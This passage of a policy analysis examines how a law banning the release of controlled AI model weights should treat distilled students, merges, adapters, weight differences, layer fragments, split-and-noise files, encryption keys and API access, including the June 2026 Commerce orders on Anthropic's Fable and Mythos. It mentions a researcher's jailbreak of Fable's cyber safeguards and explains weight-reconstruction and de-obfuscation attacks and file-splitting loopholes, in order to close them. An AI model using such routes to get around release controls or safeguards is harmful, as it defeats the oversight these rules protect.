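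This rule could catch people who have done nothing reckless. Hobbyists merge models that are themselves merges, so one leaked model would bring a large number of descendants under the ban. The ban should still apply to all of them, but someone who merged models without knowing about the leak should face a takedown request and no penalty.

### How much a student keeps

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published unusually clear evidence on distillation in its January 2025 technical report on R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek used about 800,000 training examples, most of them written by R1, to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families. These are the percentage scores for R1 and four of the smaller models on AIME, a hard mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

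| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 671 billion weights | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-weight student has a twentieth as many weights as R1. It reaches 91% of R1's score on the mathematics contest and 80% of R1's margin over chance on GPQA. The smallest student scores nearly as well as R1 on the easier mathematics test, but its margin over chance on GPQA is only 19% of R1's.

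These figures overstate what the students learned from R1, since Qwen and Llama were already good at mathematics. For comparison, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model by trial and error, without R1's answers, and it scored 47.0 on AIME. A model of the same size scored 72.6 after training on R1's answers, which took much less computation.

Distillation may need very few answers from the teacher model. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by the teacher, one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the Qwen model's score on AIME, a math competition, from 26.7 to 50.0, compared with 60.0 for the teacher. The most plausible explanation is that the Qwen model already had most of the knowledge and learned from the teacher how to use it, so the method would probably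 do less for a skill missing from the student model's original training.

Student models that start from another developer's weights retain less of their teacher's performance than Nvidia's Nemotron, which started as a copy of its teacher with rounded weights. The gap depends heavily on the student's size and the subject. These scores all come from mathematics, science and programming. A regulator concerned with biological weapons would want the same comparison for biology before deciding how small a student must be to be safe.

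### Existing distillation clauses would miss these students

R1's training used far fewer than 10^26 operations, and DeepSeek published the weights. But suppose the same student models had been distilled in the same way from a closed, controlled model.

The teacher's answers would have fallen far short of the diffusion rule's ten-percent test. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. Even if DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had 10,000 tokens each and the student went through them three times, that would be 24 billion tokens, about 0.13% of the total. The test assumes that a developer trains a student on the teacher's text from the beginning, but these developers added the teacher's answers to a finished model, which takes far less compute.

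The RAISE Act's clause would not cover the 32-billion-weight student because training it costs too little. Fine-tuning it on 24 billion tokens takes about 4.6 × 10^21 operations, which costs less than $5,000 at SB 1047's implied rate. Including Alibaba's original training run brings the total to about $3.5 million, still below the $5 million threshold.

The act's definition of distillation also requires the student model to be smaller than its teacher and to have "similar or equivalent capabilities". Comparing the student's capabilities with the teacher's has the same fault here as for compressed copies. The word "smaller" creates another gap, because a student as large as its teacher would be exempt.

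### The cost to people who buy answers

The law could close the gap shown by DeepSeek's distilled models by covering every model trained on any amount of a controlled model's output, but it would then cover a great many harmless models too.

Suppose a furniture shop buys 50,000 sample replies to customers from Larkfield's API, at 500 tokens each, and uses them to fine-tune a published model with 8 billion weights. The fine-tuning takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^7) = 1.2 × 10^18 operations and costs about a dollar. Under the repaired clause, the shop's customer-service model would be controlled. The clause could also cover models from developers who never bought any output, because text from the leading models is now widespread on the public web and anyone who trains on web pages picks some of it up.

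If the mandate forbids only publication, the burden is limited, because the shop can keep using its model and most businesses that fine-tune on purchased answers don't want to post the weights. But some university groups and small companies do, and these groups contribute much of the useful work on open-weight models and can least afford a safety evaluation. Almost any test of a model that cost a dollar to train would cost more than the training.

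The law should treat distilled models differently from fine-tuned and merged ones. A fine-tuned copy starts with all of its parent's capabilities, so it makes sense to presume that it is dangerous. A distilled student has only the capabilities it gained from its own earlier training and the teacher's answers, and nobody would seriously presume that the furniture shop's model is dangerous. Distillation from a controlled model is a reason to test the student before publication, but the law should ban publishing it only if the student itself reaches the fixed level of dangerous capability.

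Larkfield should have the heaviest duty to test, because it knows which of its models are controlled, can collect as many answers as it likes, and already has the evaluations. If it wants to publish a student of its own controlled model, it should have to test that student, however small. For outside developers, the duty could apply only when the student is above a certain size and the seller has told them that the teacher is controlled. DeepSeek's results partly support a size limit, since its smallest student lost most of the harder skills, but the regulator would have to lower the limit as small models improve.

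An outside developer could still buy a thousand well-chosen answers, use them to train a harmful student model that stays just under the limit, and publish it. The alternative is to require everyone who fine-tunes a small model to test it, and the current evidence doesn't seem strong enough to justify that.

### When the customer publishes the derivative

Suppose the hospital gets its medical model under a contract forbidding it to share the weights. A contractor fine-tunes the model on discharge letters and posts the result on Hugging Face to get help with a bug. Larkfield's law binds only developers. Larkfield posted nothing, and it is unclear whether anyone else here is a developer.

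Under Ball's draft statute, the contractor would be a developer, because anyone who fine-tunes a model or substantially modifies its weights "is a developer of that fine-tuned model". The hospital might be one as well, if it set the goals of the training and directed the work. But the general definition requires a developer to determine "training or fine-tuning objectives", so a contractor who posted the hospital's files without changing them would not be a developer. A mandate addressed only to developers would therefore not apply to that contractor, though it would apply to one who had altered the model.

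Other approaches leave responsibility with the original company. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* reads an earlier version of the California bill as imposing no requirements on derivative models, so for anyone who builds on Meta's Llama 3, "the safety question is Meta's". This is reasonable where Meta has chosen to publish the weights, because everything users do with them follows from that choice. Larkfield, by contrast, sold one copy under contract, and its customer's contractor broke the terms. The EU's one-third test would also give the contractor no provider's duties, since training on a few billion tokens of discharge letters takes far less than a third of the compute used for the original training.

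In The SAFE AI Act, Hashim and colleagues describe a liability regime that would hold developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That regime covers what a model does after somebody runs it, whereas a non-release mandate has to assign liability for the upload, which is a person's act and may come months before any harm. If the posted medical model later hurt someone, at least two parties could count as its developer, and a court would need to know which of them the statute meant.

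Slater (2026) points out in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that many proposals assume one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens downstream, and he objects that open-source development often doesn't work that way. A closed-weight model that Larkfield sells to a hospital fits the assumption better. Larkfield chooses the customer, writes the contract and can refuse to deliver until it has inspected the hospital's security, but after delivery it can do little except sue.

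Liability could follow that division. Anyone who knowingly publishes a controlled model or a covered derivative would be liable, whether or not they had changed the weights. Larkfield would be liable if it had been careless about something it controlled, such as by selling to a buyer with no security staff or failing to explain that fine-tuned versions stay covered. The hospital would be responsible for how it chose and supervised the contractor.

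One objection is that Larkfield may be the only party with enough money for a fine to matter. Bankrupting a clinic doesn't undo a leak, and Larkfield would vet its customers more carefully if it always paid the fine for their leaks. But a developer in that position would probably stop selling copies, and hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside server would lose the most. Requiring Larkfield to insure against its customers' leaks might be a tolerable compromise, if any insurer could price an irreversible loss.

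A ban on publishing weights should apply to companies of every size, because a small company can upload a file as easily as a large one. Many AI laws exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act, for example, places its main duties on developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. Those thresholds are sensible for a duty to write safety frameworks, but a publication ban that used them would not cover the hospital or its contractor, which would fall far below both.

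Liability based on knowledge also depends on each recipient being told what the files are. Someone who finds the contractor's upload, merges it with another medical model and reposts it may not know that the result derives from Larkfield's model. The mandate could require Larkfield to attach a notice to every copy it hands over, and require customers to keep that notice on anything they make from the weights. A dishonest contractor would delete the notice, but the deletion would be good evidence that the contractor knew what the files were.

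## Do adapters, weight differences, fragments and encrypted files count?

Unlike the complete models described so far, the adapter in Larkfield's second request does nothing by itself, and nobody outside the company has the model it needs. Developers also produce files that record the differences between two models' weights, files that hold a single layer, and encrypted archives. Some of these files are harmless, while others let someone obtain a whole model, and a regulator can't tell which from the size of the file.

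### What an adapter gives away

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The usual kind of adapter comes from *LoRA* (2021), which proposed leaving the original matrix unchanged and learning a change to add to it. Storing the change in full would take as much space as the original matrix, so the adapter stores two thin matrices, one tall and one wide, whose product is the change. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in the tall matrix, which equals the number of rows in the wide one.

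*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of values in an adapter as its rank times the total number of inputs and outputs of the matrix it modifies. For a matrix with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, an adapter of rank 16 has 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 values. That is about 0.4% of the roughly 67 million values in the matrix. Rank 16 is an ordinary choice. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers ranks from 8 to 128 and recommends starting with 16.

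An adapter file discloses changes to a model's weights without disclosing the original weights. Suppose a matrix has weights of 0.42 and −1.37 in the top row, and 0.08 and 0.91 in the bottom row. A rank-1 adapter for it stores a column (0.1, 0.2) and a row (0.3, −0.1), which multiply to give changes of 0.03 and −0.01 for the top row, and 0.06 and −0.02 for the bottom. Adding these changes to the original matrix gives 0.45, −1.38, 0.14 and 0.89. Somebody who has only the adapter can work out that the first weight rose by 0.03, but not that it started at 0.42.

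Larkfield's adapter for legal drafting therefore reveals little about the controlled model, and posting it is safe while the base model stays private. If a thief puts the base model online next year, anyone will be able to merge the two files into the same fine-tuned model that Larkfield would get, and a mandate that covers derivatives covers that model. The law could require Larkfield to take the adapter down then, although copies would remain. That risk seems acceptable for legal drafting but much less so for an adapter that removes safeguards or teaches virology, and a regulator could reasonably forbid those even while the base model is private.

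A small adapter can hold much of what a model gains from further training. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), adapters that changed only 0.27% to 0.49% of the base model's parameters matched the accuracy of models that had gone through full reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on two mathematics benchmarks. Training each adapter took only 100 problems. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters perform about as well as full fine-tuning in most cases where a developer trains a finished model further. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes a method that can shrink an adapter to a single trained value.

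An exemption for files below, say, 1% of a model's size would therefore be a mistake. If a developer makes a controlled model by training an adapter on top of a published model, the adapter contains the entire difference between the two, so posting that small file gives everyone the controlled model.

### Weight differences

An adapter stores a weight difference in compact form. The simplest way to store the difference is to subtract one model's weights from the other's and save every result, which makes a file as large as the model. In the four-weight example, that file would contain 0.03, −0.01, 0.06 and −0.02.

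If the original model is public and the fine-tuned one is controlled, anyone can add the weight difference to the original and get the controlled model. If the fine-tuned model is public and the original is controlled, anyone can subtract the difference from the fine-tuned model and get the original. If neither model is public, outsiders can do very little with the difference.

Academic groups used weight differences in 2023 to share models built on LLaMA, whose licence did not let them pass on Meta's weights. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) announced on 13 March a version of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. The group published the training recipe and data but not the weights. A month later, it posted the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, with instructions for combining that difference with LLaMA's weights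 to rebuild Alpaca, according to the upload record of Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023).

The team behind Vicuna, another model built on LLaMA, had already published its weights as a difference on 30 March. The documentation for FastChat, the team's software, gives the reason as "to comply with the LLaMA model license". LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* told users that they could not use the difference directly and had to apply it to the original LLaMA weights. The conversion program needed about 30 gigabytes of memory for the smaller version of Vicuna. From 22 June the team posted complete weights instead.

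This method kept Meta's weights out of the upload, which was all the licence required. It did very little to keep Vicuna from the public, because LLaMA had been available by torrent for nearly four weeks when the first weight difference appeared. A developer forbidden to release a controlled model could publish it the same way if the law covered only the weights themselves. The diffusion rule's definition would not clearly prevent this because, as with a merged model, no training run produced the numbers in the file.

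### Layers, experts and checkpoints

If Larkfield's model has 80 layers of equal size, each contains 12.5 billion weights. A researcher who studies how models work might want to publish one layer, and nobody could run it or rebuild the other 79 from it. The same is usually true of a single expert, but there are exceptions. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) mentions FlexOlmo, a mixture-of-experts design whose developers train modules independently and can include or omit each one. If a developer published everything except a module trained on virology, that module would be the only part left to protect.

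A training checkpoint, a copy that the developer saves partway through training, is a complete model, and a late one can be almost as good as the final version. Under the diffusion rule's count, a checkpoint saved after 9.9 × 10^25 operations would fall below the threshold even if the finished model took 1.01 × 10^26. Anyone who downloaded it could do the remaining 2 × 10^24 operations for about $2 million, at the price implied by SB 1047. The Bureau of Industry and Security grouped a model's checkpoints together only when counting generated training data, not when deciding which weights to control. A mandate should cover the checkpoints of a controlled model unless they pass the same capability test as any other copy.

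Some designs deliberately put a fragment of the model on the user's machine. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) studies an arrangement in which the user runs the first few layers of a proprietary model and sends the intermediate results to the provider, which runs the rest. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also describes a three-part version, in which the user holds the last layers as well.

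Splitting a model between the user's machine and the cloud is meant to keep the user's text private. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, ran the first two and last two layers of a 32-layer Mistral model locally and the other 28 in the cloud. Only about 8 kilobytes of intermediate results per token crossed the network, but an attacker on the cloud side could still recover about 59% of the tokens. With eight local layers, that fell to about 35%, so a privacy-conscious customer has a reason to ask for more of the model's layers.

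Larkfield could offer its hospital a design like this. The text would stay on the hospital's machines, and Larkfield could end the service by refusing to run its share of the layers. A ban on releasing "any part" of the weights would forbid the arrangement.

### How many layers must stay hidden

A split's safety depends on whether the user can reconstruct the missing layers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, tested this by treating some layers of published models as secret. The attacker had all the other layers, knew the architecture and could query the whole model. The researchers filled the secret layers with random numbers, then trained the patched model on about 51,000 of the original's answers. These are the rebuilt copies' scores as a percentage of the original's, averaged over a wide range of benchmarks.

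| Hidden layers | Llama 2, 70 billion weights | Llama 2, 7 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last layer | 77.9 | 86.5 | 73.7 |
| The first layer (first two in the largest model) | 21.9 | 25.3 | 22.5 |
| Everything after the sixth layer | 21.8 | 24.4 | 22.4 |
| The whole model | 22.8 | 25.9 | 22.8 |

Even when the whole model was hidden, the copies scored more than a fifth as high as the original, mostly by guessing on multiple-choice tests. The copies in the lower three rows scored almost nothing on programming and arithmetic.

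In both 7-billion-weight models, the first and last layers each hold about 3% of the weights, but hiding the first protects the model almost as well as hiding everything, while hiding the last protects it very little. A legal threshold based on the percentage of weights released would therefore treat the two cases the same. The gap also widened when the attacker had more data. With 500,000 examples, the copy of the smaller Llama rose from 86.5% to 96.9% of the original's score when only the last layer was hidden, and from 25.3% to 25.8% when only the first was hidden.

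These results support split designs in which the provider keeps most of the layers, but they give weaker support for publishing 78 of a model's 80 layers. A company with a large budget could train the missing layers on far more than 500,000 examples, which Huang and colleagues did not test. If the controlled model was fine-tuned from a published one, an attacker could fill the gap with the published model's layers instead of random numbers and would probably do much better. Publishing most of the layers also leaves less to steal. For Larkfield's model, the two withheld layers take up 50 gigabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the full model.

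### Two files of noise

A percentage rule also fails for a simpler reason, which is that each weight can be split between two files and recovered by combining them. A computer stores a 16-bit weight as one of 65,536 patterns, which it can treat as a whole number from 0 to 65,535. If a weight is stored as 23,511, Larkfield picks a random number from the same range, say 50,000, and puts it in file A. It subtracts the random number from the weight, adds 65,536 if the result is negative, and puts the answer, 39,047, in file B. Anyone with both files can add the two numbers and subtract 65,536 if the total is above 65,535, which gives 23,511 again.

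If Larkfield does this for every weight, with a fresh random number each time, neither file alone reveals anything about the weights. File A is unrelated to the model, and without file A, each number in file B is equally consistent with every possible weight. Each file contains 0% of the weights by any reasonable measure, but together they contain the whole model.

If Larkfield posts file A on Monday, it has published random numbers, and a regulator has nothing to object to. When it posts file B on Friday, it publishes the model. If it posts the files in the opposite order, file A completes the release, even though it contains the same random numbers. Whether posting a file counts as a release under the law therefore has to depend on what is already public.

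### Encrypted weights and their keys

Encryption works much like the two files of noise, except that a short key replaces one of the files. With a common cipher, a 16-byte key can decrypt all 2 terabytes of Larkfield's weights. Export law already has rules for both the encrypted file and the key.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* (section 734.18 of the EAR) exempts sending or storing unclassified technology that is encrypted end to end. This means that the data stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient and no third party gets the means to decrypt it. The encryption must meet a federal standard or be at least as effective, and the sender must not intentionally store the data in a country under a US arms embargo. Because the diffusion rule classed weights as technology, Larkfield could have kept a backup encrypted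 this way in Brazil without a licence.

The rules also restrict passing on the password, because the exemption would otherwise make little sense. Under section 734.19, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Transfer of access information* (2016), anyone who would need a licence to transfer the technology needs a comparable one to transfer access information, if they know that the transfer would lead to an unauthorized release. The parallel definition in the arms-export rules, reproduced in FindLaw's *Access Information*, lists decryption keys, network access codes and passwords as examples. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release* adds that using such information to cause a release also requires authorization, even if only the person using the key sees the result.

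A non-release mandate could borrow most of this. Storing encrypted weights, or sending them to oneself, would not be a release, and knowingly publishing the key would count as publishing whatever it decrypts. Hosting by a partner would need its own rule, because a machine has to decrypt the weights to run them. A mandate could also set a minimum encryption strength, as the arms-export rules do. According to a comparison on JD Supra, those rules require other encryption methods to be at least comparable to 128 bits of security.

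The mandate should not extend the exemption in section 734.18 to encrypted files that the public can download. That section lets the sender and the recipient be the same person, and says that the ability to access a properly encrypted file is not a release, so a developer could argue that an encrypted archive on an open website is just a backup. Thousands of people could save the archive and wait for an employee to leak the key or for somebody to break the cipher, and nobody could then recall their copies. The mandate should forbid posting encrypted weights publicly even if the developer keeps the key secret. Developers would lose very little, since they can store backups privately.

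Scrambling weights is weaker than encrypting them. Companies that put models on phones and other devices sometimes scramble the weights so that the device's main processor can compute with them without revealing them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that adding completely random noise is secure, but point out that undoing it takes as much work as the original calculation. Practical schemes therefore use methods that need less computation, such as reordering or rescaling the columns of a matrix. Zhou and colleagues built an attack that extracted close working copies from several of these schemes, using the published model on which the scrambled one was based. The law should treat a scrambled file as an altered copy of the weights.

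A different kind of key unlocks a hidden ability in a model whose weights are fully public. El Feghali and colleagues trained small models so that swapping about 5% of their weights according to a secret list unlocks extra skills or knowledge. One model memorized 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key but none without it. Knowing 85% of the key helped little more than knowing 5%. They calculate that the key for a model with 100 billion weights would take up about 266 kilobytes, while a comparable adapter would take up 1.9 gigabytes.

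This could eventually let developers publish the harmless part of a model while keeping dangerous skills locked. It would be a poor basis for an exemption at present, because El Feghali and colleagues trained models with at most 650 million weights, tried only three kinds of attack, and offered no proof that the lock is secure. The export rules also have a gap here, because the file that the key unlocks is not encrypted. A mandate should define a key by its effect, so that the definition covers a list of swaps as well as a password.

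### Any part, a substantial part, or enough to rebuild the model

The simplest wording forbids publishing "any part" of a controlled model's weights. This clearly covers both a single layer and the 78 layers. But it also forbids useful research and the hospital's split model, and it doesn't clearly cover a weight difference or a key.

A law that forbade releasing "a substantial part" of the weights would still allow the release of a single layer. Lawyers would then argue about what "substantial" means, and the experiment on hidden layers suggests that no numerical threshold would settle the argument.

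A reconstruction test would instead forbid publishing anything that, combined with what is already public, lets a skilled person rebuild the model. The table compares the three wordings, taking "substantial" to mean more than half of the weights.

| What somebody posts | Any part | A substantial part | Reconstruction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter for a secret base model | Disputed | Free | Free |
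| Difference between a controlled model and a published one | Disputed | Disputed | Covered |
| One layer of 80 | Covered | Free | Free |
| Every layer except the last | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Every layer except the first two | Covered | Covered | Depends on how well attacks work |
| The second of two noise files | Disputed | Disputed | Covered |
| Key to an encrypted file that is already public | Free | Free | Covered |
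| Encrypted file, key still secret | Disputed | Disputed | Free, so it needs a separate ban |

The reconstruction test is the best of the three, but it needs limits. Taken literally, it could cover a training recipe. Stanford CRFM described Alpaca as cheap to reproduce, and anyone with LLaMA could use the recipe and data to make a very similar model. To exclude recipes and research papers, the test should apply only to data computed from the controlled model's weights and to keys that unlock such data. It should also exclude the model's ordinary answers, which the rule on distilled models already covers. "Rebuild" should mean producing a working version without repeating most of the training.

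"Already public" should include leaked files. Counting them strengthens a reconstruction test, because each leak increases the number of files the ban covers, but it would weaken a ban that kept the diffusion rule's parity exclusion. As with merged models, people outside the developer should face penalties only if they knew about the leak.

The "skilled person" comes from patent law, where courts ask what someone with ordinary skill in a field would find obvious. Courts usually answer that question years later, with expert witnesses. A developer needs the answer before uploading anything, and for a large fragment can get it only by attempting the reconstruction, as Huang and colleagues did. The regulator could simplify this by listing files that developers may post without asking, such as statistics about the weights, a single layer, or a harmless adapter for a base model that has stayed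 private. For anything larger, the developer would have to apply and submit the results of a serious attempt at reconstruction.

Even the listed files can reveal a model in combination. Larkfield could post one permitted layer a week and have the whole model online in a year and a half. Several published derivatives can also together reveal their shared base model. The regulator should therefore test each new file along with everything the developer has already published from the same model. It should also combine the files of people who act together, because otherwise one could post file A and another file B.

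## Does answering queries through an API release the weights?

Larkfield's sixth request is to open a public API while keeping the weights on its own servers. A mandate meant to stop publication but allow this business has to define "release" to exclude API access. Export law shows what can happen when a rule doesn't mention access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department treated the use of two hosted models as an export, and their developer switched both off for everyone.

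### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable was a version of Mythos for general use, with safeguards to stop it from doing cybersecurity tasks. A researcher at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying the jailbreak was enough to make a cyber weapon work. But Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

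On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it, until further notice, to apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement expressly included deemed exports, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter from a copy Bloomberg obtained.

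That sentence doesn't mention an API, a prompt or an answer. On a narrow reading, it only stopped Anthropic from sending the models' files abroad or showing them to foreigners, so customers could have kept asking questions. Anthropic understood it as an order to "suspend all access" by foreign nationals, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everybody.

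A second letter, dated 26 June, supported Anthropic's reading. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that there were now enough safeguards "to permit certain trusted partners to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model". Anthropic therefore no longer needed a licence to export Mythos to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick used "access" and "export" to mean the same thing. The letter left the restrictions on Fable in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

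On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement, which repeats the terms of the first letter and says a licence is "no longer required" for any of them. Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to search its models for security flaws, report malicious use and work with the government on later launches.

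The government was able to get the models switched off and on again only because Anthropic hosted them. If the company had published Fable's weights on 9 June, a letter three days later would have had very little effect.

### What the export rules mean by "release"

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Commerce often sends such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

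The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither provision determines whether a company exports anything by answering a prompt, so the answer depends on the general definitions in the EAR.

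If the user is inside the United States, answering a query is a deemed export only if it releases technology or source code to a foreign person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* recognises a release in two cases, when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or when somebody exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person, orally or in writing.

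Suppose a Canadian student in Ohio asks Fable how photosynthesis works. A server runs the model on the prompt and sends back an explanation. The explanation reveals none of the weights or source code, and the written exchange is only about biology. Under the section's wording, Anthropic has not released the model to the student.

The Bureau read "release" narrowly when it wrote the definition in 2016. *Get Ready Here They Come*, an account of the new definitions by the law firm Wiley, explains that an inspection must actually reveal the controlled information, and that "theoretical or potential access" is generally not a release. For example, there would generally be no release if a visiting engineer could have opened a controlled file but never did. An API customer has even less access than that engineer, because the customer cannot open the file containing the weights.

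The EAR also count sending an item out of the United States as an export, but an API sends a user in another country only the answer. The Bureau has long classed cloud computing as a service that the EAR don't cover, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Mayer Brown traces this position to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on widely. All three were still on the Bureau's website at the end of June 2026.

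Congress seems to have understood the law in the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law didn't cover such use. The bill is decent evidence of what legislators believed, but weaker evidence of what the law means, because legislatures also pass bills to settle doubts about existing law.

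Export rules for ordinary software support the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a tool turns it into object code, which a computer runs. Giving source code to a foreigner in the United States can be a deemed export, but giving them object code can't, even though an engineer can, with effort, work backwards from it to something like the source. Harvard Law Review argues that if the mere possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of copying a model's skills through its answers shouldn't make answering queries one.

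The comparison with object code is much more useful for the student in Ohio than for a user in Toronto, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code abroad can still need a licence. Weights also aren't object code. The diffusion rule listed them as technology, which the exclusion doesn't cover.

If every answer releases the model, Anthropic had already released Fable to anyone who signed up, so Fable might count as "published" and fall outside the EAR. Harvard Law Review mentions this exception as a plausible way out for Anthropic, but it might not work. Commerce could point to any terms of use that limited what customers did with the answers, and the exception would hardly help with Mythos, which Anthropic had meant for governments and selected companies. Still, Commerce would be in the awkward position of arguing that Anthropic was releasing Fable to the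 whole world without making it public.

### Where the Commerce Department has a case

The letter applied straightforwardly in at least one case. Some of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals, and those who work directly with the weights hold the technology. Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls for this reason, but adds that barring such employees might have excluded some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. A control on weights alone would not have applied to ordinary users.

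Commerce could argue that answering users' queries is a release because distillation makes access as good as a copy of the weights. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted capabilities from its models by querying them systematically. The worry is real, but this reading of "release" covers far too much. Even the answer to the student's question about photosynthesis would be a release, because somebody might train a model on it along with millions of other answers. If only a large campaign of queries counts, the definition would have to state how many answers make a release, and it doesn't.

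Another theory doesn't depend on the word "release". The export control statute defines technology as information "necessary" (the regulations use "required") for developing, producing or using another item. If a user in Lyon asks the model for help building a controlled tool for breaking into computers, and it helps, the answer Anthropic has sent to France may itself be controlled technology, even though the weights stayed in the United States.

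This is the better of the two arguments, and it could well justify controls on some answers, but it can't easily justify the letter. Lutnick required a licence for the models, not for a class of answers, and did not identify the controlled items that those answers would help anyone build. An answer about photosynthesis isn't technology under any reading. Commerce would have to argue that all foreign use must stop until the filters work, because nobody can tell in advance which prompt will produce a controlled answer. The dispute between the two sides was over whether the filters worked. Harvard Law Review also objects that answers nobody has yet requested are at most potential access.

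Commerce could also say that the model as a whole is the controlled technology. Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time the department had treated a whole model that way, rather than its weights or source code. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, and the word was not written with language models in mind. Even if the model is the controlled item, Commerce still has to show that using it is the same as receiving it.

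On the text of the EAR, the case against treating access as release is clearly stronger. That was little help to Anthropic's customers, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually obey a doubtful order first and dispute it later. A service can therefore shut down over a vague verb, even if a court would eventually have read that verb narrowly.

### The suit that ended without a ruling

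One customer, Legion LegalTech, filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in Washington on 23 June. Legion makes litigation software, had built its platform on Fable, and had employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that it asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that models are "informational materials", which a US sanctions statute exempts from control.

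Diana Shutzer, a lawyer at the firm that represented Legion, said the case "was never just about Legion" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). But Legion dropped the suit once it had Fable back, so no judge decided whether answering a prompt is an export.

Congress made little more progress. On 18 June four members of Congress, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), sent Lutnick a dozen questions. They asked him to name every legal authority behind the letter and to say whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute sets for emerging technologies. They also asked whether other models still in public use, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. If so, the order would have hurt Anthropic's customers a good deal while keeping little from a hostile intelligence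 service.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the Bureau had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". "Dissemination" suggests spreading copies, and in the reported testimony Kessler did not argue that answering a prompt does that. But he added that companies now know the Bureau has tools to limit dissemination if they don't share their models with the government before launch, as the president invited them to do in a June executive order.

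A future administration could therefore send another such letter and reopen the question. Anyone drafting a non-release mandate should assume that officials and companies will read "release" as broadly as they did in June, unless the text rules out that reading.

### The diffusion rule's answer

The diffusion rule, which controlled weights in far more detail than the June letter did, had not restricted API access. AGORA's copy of the rule includes the guidelines for approved data centres, which let operators offer access to models through an API or rent out computers to run them. Under the guidelines, this "would only become prohibited if equivalent restrictions are put in place" for computers in the United States. Larkfield could have kept its weights in an approved data centre abroad and sold answers from there.

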